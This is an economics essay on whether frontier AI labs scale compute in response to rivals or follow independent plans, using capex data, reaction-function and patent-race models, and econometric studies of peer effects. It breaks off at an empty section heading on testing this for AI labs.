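# Do Frontier AI Labs Scale to Match Rivals or Follow Independent Plans?

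## What it means for one lab to respond to another

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The five with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). They all depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Each lab could decide how much compute to buy by watching its rivals or by following its own plan. Which of these it does is partly an ordinary question about competition among a few large firms, but it also matters for AI safety, because a lab that considers slowing down has to guess what the others would do.

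The companies that pay for most of this compute have been raising their spending together. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that expected 2026 capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, rose at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft between January and October 2026 (the January figure for Microsoft is an estimate). With SpaceX included, the 2026 total is as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which describes Microsoft's share as part of "keeping up in the AI race". That phrase implies that each company spends because the others do, but the same totals could have other causes.

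### Four reasons for spending to rise together

Suppose two pizzerias on the same street both start spending more on delivery drivers in the same month. One may have hired more drivers because the other did, fearing it would lose customers to a faster rival. Or each may have planned the increase over the winter, based on its own orders, and the timing coincided. A football tournament may have increased orders at both. Or drivers may have become scarce across town, so that both pizzerias pay higher wages, possibly for the same number of drivers.

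All four stories have counterparts among AI companies. *Matching* means that a lab spends more because a rival spends more, and would spend less if the rival spent less. An *independent plan* is a spending path that a lab sets from its own forecasts and finances and would keep to even if a rival changed course. The lab can still revise such a plan, even every week, as its own sales figures come in. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, attributes Anthropic's recent search for more compute to fast-growing demand for its models, which sounds like an independent plan. But the distinction is a little blurry even in this case, because demand for Anthropic's models depends partly on how good rival models are, and rivals' compute helps make those models better.

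A *common shock* moves every company at once without any of them responding to another. In the earnings reports of late October 2026, Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon at the same time. Demand like that would have led all three to build more data centers even if they had never read each other's reports. Common shocks can also push spending down. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over worries about AI capex. If investors became unwilling to finance data centers, several builders might cut back in the same quarter without responding to each other.

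The remaining explanation, a *shared shortage*, is easy to confuse with a jump in demand, and the two often occur together. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the same pressure in memory chips, which every data center needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A lab that rented the same number of chips at the new price would report 30% more spending without having expanded. Shortages can also hold spending down. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because capacity from outside suppliers was late. In a shortage,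 unlike a jump in demand alone, the chips one lab gets are chips another lab goes without, even if spending rises at every company.

More than one of these is probably true at once. To tell them apart, we can imagine that one lab cancels a data center and nothing else changes. A rival that had been matching that lab would trim its own plans. A rival with an independent plan would carry on, and so would one that had only been responding to the same news. During a chip shortage, a rival might take the chips that the first lab no longer needed.

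### The reaction function

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a reaction function, the rule that gives a firm's best choice for each possible choice by its rivals. For two labs the simplest version is a straight line:

x = a + b·y

Here x is the lab's own spending and y is the rival's. The term a covers all influences on the lab's spending that are unrelated to the rival, such as the lab's sales forecast or cash. The slope b is the number of extra dollars the lab spends for each extra dollar the rival spends.

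Suppose one pizzeria owner follows the rule x = 2 + 0.5·y, where x is the number of drivers the owner wants and y is the number at the pizzeria across the road. This owner wants four drivers when the rival has four, and five when the rival has six. The slope, b, is positive because slow delivery loses customers. Another owner might expect each additional driver across the road to take orders away, leaving less work for the owner's own drivers. That owner's rule could be x = 6 − 0.5·y, which gives four drivers when the rival has four but three when the rival has six. A third owner, who serves a loyal neighborhood, hires four drivers however many the rival has, so b is zero. All three owners hire four drivers when the rival has four, so observing them only at that point would not show which rule each one follows.

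If the slope is above zero, the lab matches its rival, and if it is below zero, the lab offsets. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) calls the two firms' choices strategic complements in the first case and strategic substitutes in the second. Which case applies depends on how the rival's spending changes the value of the lab's next dollar of spending. A rival's new data center may well hurt the lab's profits in either case. The lab matches if the data center also makes one more dollar of the lab's own spending more worthwhile, for example because falling behind would now do it more harm. It offsets if the data center makes that dollar less worthwhile, because the rival has already won the customers whom the extra chips would have served.

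A common shock raises a at both labs and leaves b unchanged, while an independent plan means b = 0. A shortage changes a at every lab by raising prices, and it tends to lower b because each order by a rival leaves fewer chips to buy.

No published study has yet measured b for AI labs. The straight line is a simplification, because the slope may differ between labs and with the size of the change. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals do not react to a very small cut by one lab but slow down after a large one. The model's numbers are assumptions about a scenario, so it shows only that the response can depend on the size of the cut in this way.

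### What a lab actually chooses

"Spending" covers several decisions, and b could have a different sign for each of them.

A lab first decides how much compute to contract for in total, and it can change this only slowly. According to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, its contracts run from one to twenty years, and some of the capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic commits to compute well ahead of expected demand and owes much of the money even if its customers use little (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A lab in this position can respond to a rival's announcement by signing another contract, but most of the chips will arrive much later. Shrinking in response to a rival's cutback would be even harder.

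The research share is the fraction of compute that a lab puts into making models more capable, as opposed to serving customers or doing safety research. It can change much faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers in 2025, after research and development took more the year before. A lab that raised its research share from 50% to 60% would have a fifth more research compute without signing a new contract, but less compute for customers. The share can also change regardless of what rivals do. If more customers turn up than the lab had forecast, it must either ration their use or take chips away from research. In Gan's model of the race, each lab chooses only its research share, while its stock of compute doubles every six months regardless.

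The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small share of a lab's research and development (R&D) compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments, generating training data, and models that are never released. The estimates have wide error bars and are no longer recent, but at OpenAI's ratio a lab could double its final run by moving about a tenth of its R&D compute budget from other work. It could therefore respond to a rival's very large model with an equally large one without either lab changing its total spending.

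The quickest way for a lab to respond to a rival is to change a release date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models release timing as a game in which each developer decides every month whether to pay the fixed cost of releasing a new frontier version or let the current one age. In the paper's data, Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. Training a frontier model takes longer than a week, so if Anthropic was responding, it was choosing when to release a model that was already well advanced. Some of the closeness must be chance, because when several labs release often, one launch will regularly fall just after another.

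A lab could hold a finished model and release it within days of a rival's launch, while buying compute on a schedule it set two years earlier. Someone who followed only the launches would see a fierce race, even though the lab's compute contracts might show no reaction to the rival.

### Who makes the decision

The discussion so far has treated "the lab" as a single decision-maker, which is seldom accurate. Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers and often rent out computing power. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

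OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company. The two labs do not fully control even the compute that runs their models. Cloud companies also offer those models to customers through their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that the developer may be unable to move the capacity used for those services to research.

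Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips and decide how many each lab gets. Google also rents chips to outside customers, and Meta needs many to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total, and that the five leading labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Hyperscaler capital spending is therefore at best a rough guide to what any lab is doing.

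When capex rises at two companies together, it can suggest a rivalry where there is none. In April 2026, Anthropic signed large new contracts with both Amazon and Google. That gave each supplier a reason to build, so capex could rise at both because of Anthropic's decision.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic and customers of it, and Anthropic's prospectus also describes them as its suppliers and competitors. It warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that what they learn about Anthropic's requirements could inform their own strategies. A company can only match what it knows about or can guess, and one that supplies a rival's computing knows more about that rival's plans than most. Suppliers also provide financing. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.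 If Anthropic wanted to respond to Google by expanding, it might need Google's chips and money. Google gains when Anthropic rents its chips, but may lose when Anthropic's models win customers from Google's. Anthropic has begun leasing data centers that outside partners will run for it, partly to depend less on its competitors.

SpaceX shows how easily these roles can switch. It agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, a second site where it was planning a major expansion.

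### What the slope means for a pause

Suppose one lab cuts its research and has a single rival. If b for research is above zero, the rival cuts too, and the total falls by more than the first lab's cut. If b is zero, the total falls by exactly that cut. If b is between zero and minus one, the rival makes up part of the cut, and below minus one it adds more than the first lab gave up, so total research rises. Even in theory, the sign of b is not obvious in advance. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the commercial prize for leading is large enough compared with what each lab keeps without winning, and by speeding up if it is smaller. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times what each lab keeps without winning. A rule that binds every lab does not depend on rivals choosing to follow, and in the same model it achieves much more than one lab's restraint.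 The way a lab pauses may matter as well. A lab that stops training but keeps its data centers can use the chips for customers or safety research, but one that cancels its contracts during a shortage frees the chips for the next buyer in the queue, which may well be a rival that was paying it no attention.

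## What economic theory predicts about rivals' spending

Economic theory predicts that a lab may spend more or less when a rival spends more (b may be positive or negative), depending largely on what the spending buys. Extra capacity for serving customers earns less when a rival has already filled the market, while research can become more urgent when a rival is close to finishing first. The same chips can serve customers one week and train an AI model the next, so more than one kind of economic model applies to a frontier lab.

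### Capacity for serving customers

Suppose two companies rent out computing power, and the price of a unit is 150 minus the total number of units the two have built. Each unit costs 30 to build and nothing to run. A company that builds x units while its rival builds y earns (120 − x − y)·x, which is highest at

x = (120 − y)/2

The slope b is −1/2, so a company builds 40 units if its rival builds 40, but only 30 if its rival builds 60. It builds less because each unit the rival adds lowers the price the company can get for its own units. Offsetting is the usual result when firms sell similar products and compete by choosing how much to supply.

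A company can exploit this through *preemption*, which means investing early to deter or reduce a rival's later investment. If one company builds 60 units before the other starts, the other builds only 30. The first company then earns 1,800, instead of the 1,600 it would earn if both built 40 at the same time, and the latecomer earns 900. If entering the market also cost a fixed 1,000, the latecomer would stay out.

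Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that capacity deters entrants partly because a firm cannot undo it, and that some of it may sit idle as long as nobody enters. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, also treated investment as irreversible but rejected the idea that firms would leave capacity idle. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Spence's result fails a standard test of credibility because it relies on a threat that the established firm would not carry out.

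In the example, the first company might build 70 units and threaten to run them all if anyone enters. An entrant could earn at most 625 against 70 units, so an entry cost of 700 would keep it out. But once an entrant has built 30 units, the first company takes in 3,600 by running 60 of its units and only 3,500 by running all 70. An entrant that foresees this expects to earn 900, which is more than the entry cost, so the last ten units do not keep it out.

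This kind of preemption also works only if the rival responds to a large early investment by spending less. If the rival would match the investment instead, *Multimarket Oligopoly* finds that firms have a strategic reason to underinvest, to avoid provoking it.

Some of this fits AI companies well. Long-term compute contracts are hard to undo, and a lab short of chips would certainly use the ones it ordered. But while demand for AI exceeds supply, a rival's new data center still leaves many customers unserved, which weakens the example's reason for offsetting. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. In this model, competition can lower what a developer earns from additional capability, and if the market is too small, only one developer remains.

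### Races for a discovery

In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins a prize, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race between identical firms, each making one upfront investment that determines its chance of success per month. As the number of rivals grows, each firm invests less, but the discovery still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it.

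*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) replaces the upfront payment with a running cost that each firm bears until one of them wins. With this change, each firm works harder as rivalry increases. A faster rival makes either kind of spending less likely to pay off, but it also shortens the time a firm has to pay a running cost, whereas an upfront payment is spent regardless.

Another explanation for the second result is that a firm that wins today gains the prize but gives up its place in a race it might have won later. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a place in the race is worth 30, so winning today gains the firm 70. If a rival speeds up and reduces the value of that place to 20, winning today gains the firm 80, so it works harder.

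A long compute contract resembles Loury's upfront payment. Moving chips from customers to research is closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost, because the lab can move them back when the race is over. When a rival spends more, a lab could therefore sign smaller contracts but give research a larger share of its chips. Gan's model of AI labs builds on this literature.

Both models assume that the loser gets nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives the loser a payoff from copying the winner and derives an exact condition for whether a firm raises or lowers its effort when a rival's effort increases. If losing is worth less than still being in the race, the rival's effort hurts the firm, and the firm raises its own. If losing is worth more, because copying is cheap, the rival's effort helps the firm, and the firm lowers its own.

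The same payoff determines whether rivalry raises research. In one of Doraszelski's numerical examples, the winner takes everything, and each firm puts in about twice the effort that would be best for the two jointly. In another, the loser can copy immediately for free, and each firm puts in a little over half the joint optimum. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, similarly find that firms may either race to be first or enter a war of attrition, in which each would prefer the other to go first. The war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain. Whether rivalry raises research at AI labs therefore depends heavily on how quickly and cheaply one lab can reproduce another's advance.

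### Leaders and laggards

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm's past research does not affect its chance of success today, so no firm is ever ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let that chance grow with experience. They assume that the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay in until the end. If one firm starts earlier and the other cannot overtake it in experience, the later firm drops out immediately, however small the head start.

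The leader will be the first to gain enough experience that continuing is profitable even against a rival. From then on it will not quit, and the follower, with less experience, would expect to lose money by staying in the race. A follower that foresees this has no reason to start, even though it could get lucky and make the discovery first.

The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, either by completing an early stage of the research first or by catching up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues find that firms then compete hard when nearly level, and that the follower gives up only when it is far enough behind. As the delay in observing each other shrinks toward zero, a tiny head start becomes decisive again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI firms, a longer lag before deployment lets one firm build a larger lead before its rival can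 respond. Risky research has a similar effect to leapfrogging. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest, hoping that a long shot succeeds.

Once a race is decided, the leader may not respond to its rival. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and that competition affects it at most in the first stage. Such a leader would appear to follow an independent plan.

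When luck affects progress, the follower usually stays in the race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) and *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) both found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder when the gap closes. A breakthrough by the follower could therefore raise spending at both firms, and a breakthrough by the leader could lower the follower's.

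Real laggards do not always behave this way. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up dramatically and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) uses this case to motivate a model in which the laggard usually spends more than the leader. In the model, knowledge from past research keeps adding to a firm's chance of success, so a firm that has a lot of it can ease off. If knowledge brings increasing returns, however, the laggard may spend less than the leader early in the race.

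A laggard that spends more is not necessarily reacting to the leader, though, because having less knowledge to rely on is itself a reason to work harder. In Doraszelski's model, a firm with enough knowledge of its own speeds up when its rival learns more, while one with too little slows down. In one version of the model, firms slow down as a rival advances if the prize is small, but speed up if it is a hundred times larger.

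### When both firms wait

Rivalry can also delay spending. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each start an irreversible research project. The value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably, so even a firm without a rival would wait until it was high enough to justify the cost. The obvious effect of a rival is to make a firm start earlier, before the rival wins the patent.

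But over some range of patent values, if one firm starts research, the other starts at once. The first firm then gains no lead and only sets off an expensive race, so both may wait longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away and the sprint begins. Under other conditions, one firm starts clearly before the other. Greater uncertainty about the patent's value makes joint waiting more likely.

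In the waiting case, each firm responds very strongly to the other's start, even though having a rival has reduced early investment.

### The two-firm contest

A contest is a model in which firms spend to raise their chance of a prize and lose what they spent whether or not they win. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 version, a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending, just as someone who buys 21 of the 30 tickets in a raffle has a 70% chance of winning.

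Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth V. A lab that spends x against a rival that spends y has an expected payoff of

V·x/(x + y) − x

The first part is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning, and the second is the cost. One more dollar of spending raises the first part by V·y/(x + y)² dollars. This gain shrinks as x grows, so the lab should keep spending until the gain has fallen to exactly one dollar:

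V·y/(x + y)² = 1

Multiplying both sides by (x + y)² and taking the square root gives x + y = √(V·y), so the lab's best response is

x = √(V·y) − y

If the rival spends V or more, the lab does best to spend nothing.

If V is $100 million and the rival spends $9 million, the lab's best response is to spend 30 − 9, or $21 million. If the rival spends $25 million, the best response is 50 − 25, or $25 million, and if the rival spends $49 million, it is 70 − 49, or $21 million. The lab's spending rises with the rival's while the lab is the favorite, because it has a lead worth defending. It falls once the lab becomes the underdog, because each additional dollar the rival spends then makes the lab's own spending less useful.

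The slope of the best response works out as

b = (x − y)/(2y)

In theory, a lab that outspends its rival will spend more if the rival raises its spending slightly, while a lab that is outspent will spend less. If the two spend the same, neither responds to a small increase by the other. Suppose winning is worth $100 million to one lab and about $43 million to the other. They would settle at spending $21 million and $9 million. If the smaller spender then added a dollar, the larger would add about 67 cents, but if the larger added a dollar, the smaller would cut about 29 cents.

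*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows how a firm's spending changes if it can commit first. A favorite that commits first spends more than it would if both firms moved at once, because this makes the underdog cut back. An underdog that commits first spends less, to avoid provoking the favorite. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) shows that in a wide family of contests, the favorite spends more when the underdog does, while the underdog spends less when the favorite spends more. This holds as long as spending and luck turn into results in the same way for both. If one lab makes riskier bets than the other, the favorite may not match the underdog's increases.

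Spillovers can reverse the pattern. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that a leader's research may help a trailing firm that can copy it, reverse-engineer it or hire the people who did it. The trailing firm's own research becomes more effective when the leader spends more, so the trailing firm spends more in response, while the leader spends less when the trailing firm spends more. In their model, the effect of one firm's spending on the other's return from spending is proportional to the gap between the two firms, so it is still zero when they are tied.

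When two identical labs spend the same amount, an extra dollar from one doesn't change how effective the other's next dollar is. The two chances of winning always add up to one, so if a rival's extra dollar made a lab's next dollar more effective, the lab's extra dollar would make the rival's next dollar less effective. That can't happen at a tie, because the effect must be the same for both labs.

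That argument assumes a fixed prize and costs that do not change with the length of the race. Loury's model comes close to meeting both conditions, and *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) treats contests and patent races as versions of the same game. In Loury's model, a firm raises its spending when rivals raise theirs only if its monthly chance of success exceeds its rivals' combined chance plus the monthly interest rate. Two identical firms fall short by the interest rate, so each spends slightly less when the other spends more. In Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay costs until the race ends, two identical firms match each other's increases.

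### How much rivalry raises spending, and how much a firm reacts

At the tie, the two labs spend $25 million each. Without a rival, either lab could win the whole prize with a token payment, so rivalry accounts for practically all of the combined $50 million.

If one lab cuts its spending from $25 million to $24 million, the other lab's best response is to cut by about $10,000. Someone who saw only this reaction might conclude that the labs were ignoring each other, even though rivalry was the reason for nearly all their spending.

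The *level effect* of rivalry is the difference between what a firm spends with a rival and what it would spend without one. The slope b measures only the firm's reaction to a small change by the rival. In the contest at a tie, the level effect is $25 million per lab and the slope is zero. In the capacity example, a company builds 60 units alone and 40 with a rival, so the level effect is −20 units, and the slope is −1/2. When both firms wait in Weeds's model, the level effect on early investment is negative, but the response to a rival's start is strongly positive.

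A measured slope near zero therefore leaves open how much rivalry matters. It also does not prove that a lab has an independent plan, because the lab might still react to a large change in its rival's spending. In the contest, if one lab cut its spending from $25 million to $4 million, the other would cut its own from $25 million to $16 million. If the first lab cut to $1 million instead, the other would cut to $9 million. A lab with an independent plan would stay at $25 million in both cases.

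The table gives the response that each model predicts when a rival spends more or moves ahead.

| Model | Predicted response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (Spence; Dixit) | Offsetting; a first mover may preempt | Products are similar and added capacity lowers the price; the first mover cannot undo its investment and would use it |
| Race with an upfront cost (Loury) | Offsetting | Firms are identical and the winner takes all |
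| Race with running costs (Lee and Wilde) | Matching | Losing is worth less than still being in the race |
| Race with cheap copying (Doraszelski) | Offsetting | Losing is worth more than still being in the race |
| Race with a head start (Fudenberg and colleagues) | The follower quits | The race cannot support two firms, and the follower cannot leapfrog |
| Race in stages, with luck (Harris and Vickers; Grossman and Shapiro) | Both work harder when the gap narrows | Progress is uncertain and the follower can catch up |
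| Race with lasting knowledge (Doraszelski) | Matching or offsetting | Matching if the firm's own knowledge is large enough, and more likely if the prize is large |
| Irreversible start under uncertainty (Weeds) | Both wait, then start together | One firm's start makes the other start at once |
| Two-firm contest (Dixit; Kirkegaard) | Zero at a tie; the favorite matches and the underdog offsets | The prize is fixed, and spending and luck work the same way for both |
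| Contest with spillovers (Sorokin and Matros) | Zero at a tie; the laggard matches and the leader offsets | The leader's research makes the laggard's more effective |

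## Telling matching apart from common causes

In theory, b, the slope of a lab's response to a rival, can be positive, negative or zero, so determining which it is requires evidence about how firms behave. Spending has risen together at most of the largest US technology companies, although *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes Apple as a notable exception. This doesn't establish that the companies are responding to one another, because spending can move together almost perfectly even when no firm pays attention to the others.

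### A correlation of 0.9 with no response

Suppose two firms each invest

10 + 2·s + private noise

Here, s is news that both firms hear, such as a change in expected demand for AI. It averages zero and has a standard deviation, or typical swing, of 3. The private noise reflects each firm's own affairs, such as a late building permit. It has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to the news or to the other firm's noise. Neither firm takes the other's spending into account, so b is zero.

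The news contributes (2 × 3)² = 36 to the variance of each firm's spending, and the noise contributes 2² = 4. Only the news is common to both firms, so the correlation between their spending is 36/40, or 0.9. A researcher who fitted a straight line to the data would conclude that each firm spends an extra 90 cents for every extra dollar the other spends.

Real matching could produce the same correlation. If there were no shared news, but each firm spent 63 cents more for every extra dollar the other spent, the correlation would also be 0.9. Offsetting can even look like matching. If both firms hear the news, but each also cuts 50 cents for every extra dollar the other spends, the correlation is still positive, at about 0.36.

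The natural remedy is to control for the news statistically. This works if the researcher can measure s exactly, but sales forecasts and stock prices are only rough measures of what managers know. If half the variation in the researcher's measure were error, the correlation would still be 0.82 after controlling for it.

### The reflection problem

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) called the general difficulty the reflection problem. It arises when a researcher tries to tell whether a group's average behavior influences its members, for example whether teenagers drop out of school because their classmates do. Manski mentioned firms' reaction functions as another case. The average is made up of the members' own behavior, so, like a mirror image, it moves when they move, whether or not it influences them.

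Some algebra shows why this is so hard to get around. Leave out the private noise, and suppose each lab spends a + b·m + c·s, where m is the labs' average spending and c is the direct effect of the news. Averaging over all the labs gives m = a + b·m + c·s, and therefore

m = (a + c·s)/(1 − b)

One unit of good news raises average spending by c/(1 − b). Suppose the researcher sees a rise of 2. The labs may be ignoring each other (c = 2 and b = 0). Or the news may have half that direct effect, which matching then doubles (c = 1 and b = 1/2). Or it may have a larger direct effect, which offsetting then reduces (c = 3 and b = −1/2). All three explanations fit the data equally well, and more years of the same data would not distinguish them.

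The researcher also has to know which rivals each lab watches. Manski shows that researchers cannot tell from data on behavior alone which group people compare themselves with. Anthropic, for example, might follow OpenAI closely and ignore Meta. Manski also points out that people cannot respond to behavior they don't know about, so a lab cannot match a contract it has not heard of. He concludes that evidence from behavior alone is too weak, and that experiments and people's own explanations of what they do are still important.

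### Three ways round it

The most direct approach is to find a shock that directly affects only the rival. If a fire makes the rival spend $4 million less and the firm then spends $2 million less, b is 1/2. Economists call such a shock an instrument. It must change the rival's spending and affect the firm only through that change. *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?* (Leary and Roberts, 2014) explains why single events usually make poor instruments. Natural disasters and accidental deaths of chief executives are rare, and their effects spread to other firms. The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for instance, also changed the regulation that BP's competitors could expect.

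When no such shock is available, researchers can build a structural model of the industry. They specify customers' demand and each firm's costs and goals, then find the parameter values that best reproduce the firms' actual decisions. With the fitted model, they can change one firm's spending and calculate how the others would respond. Economists have done this for several individual industries. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, a model that lets firms compete only by adding capacity will tend to produce offsetting, whatever the data. Even a detailed model may not separate the two causes. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, part of what the accounting records as rivals' gains is the leader's own response to rivals.

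The timing of announcements may also help, since a response has to come after its cause. But suppose one of the two firms in the example hears the news a quarter late. The early firm's spending then correlates at 0.9 with the late firm's spending a quarter later, as if the late firm were following the early one. A firm may also move first because it expects its rival to move. Manski warns that timing solves the problem only if the researcher knows the true delay. In the studies he reviewed, researchers assumed delays ranging from none to a whole generation, usually without evidence. Timing is more convincing when an announcement comes as a surprise and the researcher looks only at the next few days, before other news arrives. A few days may be enough to see a stock price react, but a lab needs much longer to change its compute plans.

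### What studies of public companies have found

Leary and Roberts asked whether companies borrow more when others in their industry do. They used the part of the other companies' stock returns in the previous year that market and industry movements did not explain. A company's total return has a correlation of 0.37 with the average for its industry peers, but the correlation is only 0.02 for the unexplained part, so this method removes most of the news that the companies share.

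Their sample covers 9,126 companies between 1965 and 2008. When peers' average debt, as a share of assets, was one standard deviation higher, a company's own debt was about 10 percentage points higher, or roughly 0.7 points for each additional point of peers' debt. Smaller and less successful companies followed the leaders, but not vice versa. Francis, Hasan and Kostova, in *When Do Peers Matter?*, applied the same method across 47 countries and found an effect about half as large.

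The main objection, which Leary and Roberts raise themselves, is that nobody knows the true model of stock returns, so the unexplained part of a return may still reflect shared news. They therefore repeated the test using shocks to the peers' customers in other industries, and still found an effect.

Buying compute is much more like investment or R&D than like borrowing, though, and Leary and Roberts found no response in investment or R&D. They mention this result without reporting the estimates, so it is hard to know how large a response they could have missed.

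Bustamante and Frésard (2017), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, found that firms invest more in response to increased investment by their peers. Their instrument for a peer's investment is the investment of nearby companies in unrelated businesses. If a furniture maker in Austin has a competitor in Boston, for example, Boston companies in businesses such as footwear tend to invest when the competitor does, presumably because they share local information. Those companies' investment therefore helps predict the competitor's, while the Austin company is unlikely to have the same information.

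In a sample of 6,592 US public companies between 1996 and 2011, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' investment led a company to raise its own by 10% of the average level. The effect was stronger in concentrated industries and for smaller companies. In the published version, Bustamante and Frésard (2021) report that companies match each other's investment in a large majority of sectors.

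The instrument fails if the Boston news reaches Austin by some other route, because both companies would then be responding to it. To check for this, Bustamante and Frésard replaced the real competitors with random companies from the same cities in unrelated businesses, repeated this 1,000 times, and found no response. But their method would be of little use for AI labs, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area and presumably hear much the same local news.

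The two findings on investment may be compatible. Bustamante and Frésard argue that companies invest more when a competitor does partly because the competitor's spending reveals what it knows about future demand. A shock that concerns only the competitor reveals nothing about demand, so they would not expect companies to respond to Leary and Roberts's stock-price shocks. This seems to me only a partial explanation for an estimate of zero, because in Bustamante and Frésard's model a competitor's extra capacity lowers prices whatever the reason for building it, which should lead other companies to invest somewhat less.

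A firm's reason for matching its rivals can affect how it responds when they cut back. A lab that learns from its rivals' orders would probably cut back if a rival cancelled a data center for lack of customers, but it might not if the rival cancelled for safety reasons. Managers may also misread information about their rivals. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2016), in *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment*, found that companies invest significantly less after competitors' stock prices fall for reasons unrelated to the business.

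Averages over thousands of companies can also hide opposite responses. *Information, Competition, and Investment Sensitivity to Peer Stock Prices* (Ozoguz, Rebello and Wardlaw, 2018) found that a company typically invests more when its peers' average stock price is high, but less when the high price belongs to an industry leader or a more threatening rival. Frontier labs are threatening rivals to one another, so they may not respond as the average public company does.

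Research is harder to study than other investment because a rival's R&D can help a firm as well as hurt it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by adding up other firms' accumulated R&D twice for each firm, weighting it once by how close the firms are in the fields they patent in and once by how close they are in the industries they sell in. Firms that patent in the same fields can learn from each other, while firms that sell in the same industries compete for customers. As an instrument for R&D, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lower the cost of R&D more for some firms than for others, partly because the firms' inventors work in different states.

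Their sample had 705 US companies and ran from the early 1980s to 2001. When the accumulated R&D of a firm's market rivals was 10% higher, the firm's own R&D was about 0.8% higher relative to its sales, although this estimate did not use the tax instrument. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the study to 1,985 companies and to 2015. The response fell to about 0.5% with or without the instrument, though with it the margin of error just reaches zero. (Their text gives 5.4%, ten times what their coefficient implies.) They also found that 10% more R&D by rivals lowers a firm's market value by about 0.9%, so firms seem to match slightly even though their rivals' research hurts them.

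These percentages do not translate directly into b because they measure a response to the R&D that many rivals have built up over years. Chang (2012) argues that using state tax changes as an instrument gives biased estimates because states choose their own incentives. A state might, for example, offer a larger credit when its companies are already planning to expand. The method also requires firms that are close in technology but not in sales, or the reverse. Frontier labs build similar technology and sell it to many of the same customers, so the method has little variation with which to separate the two effects.

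### What a test on AI labs would need

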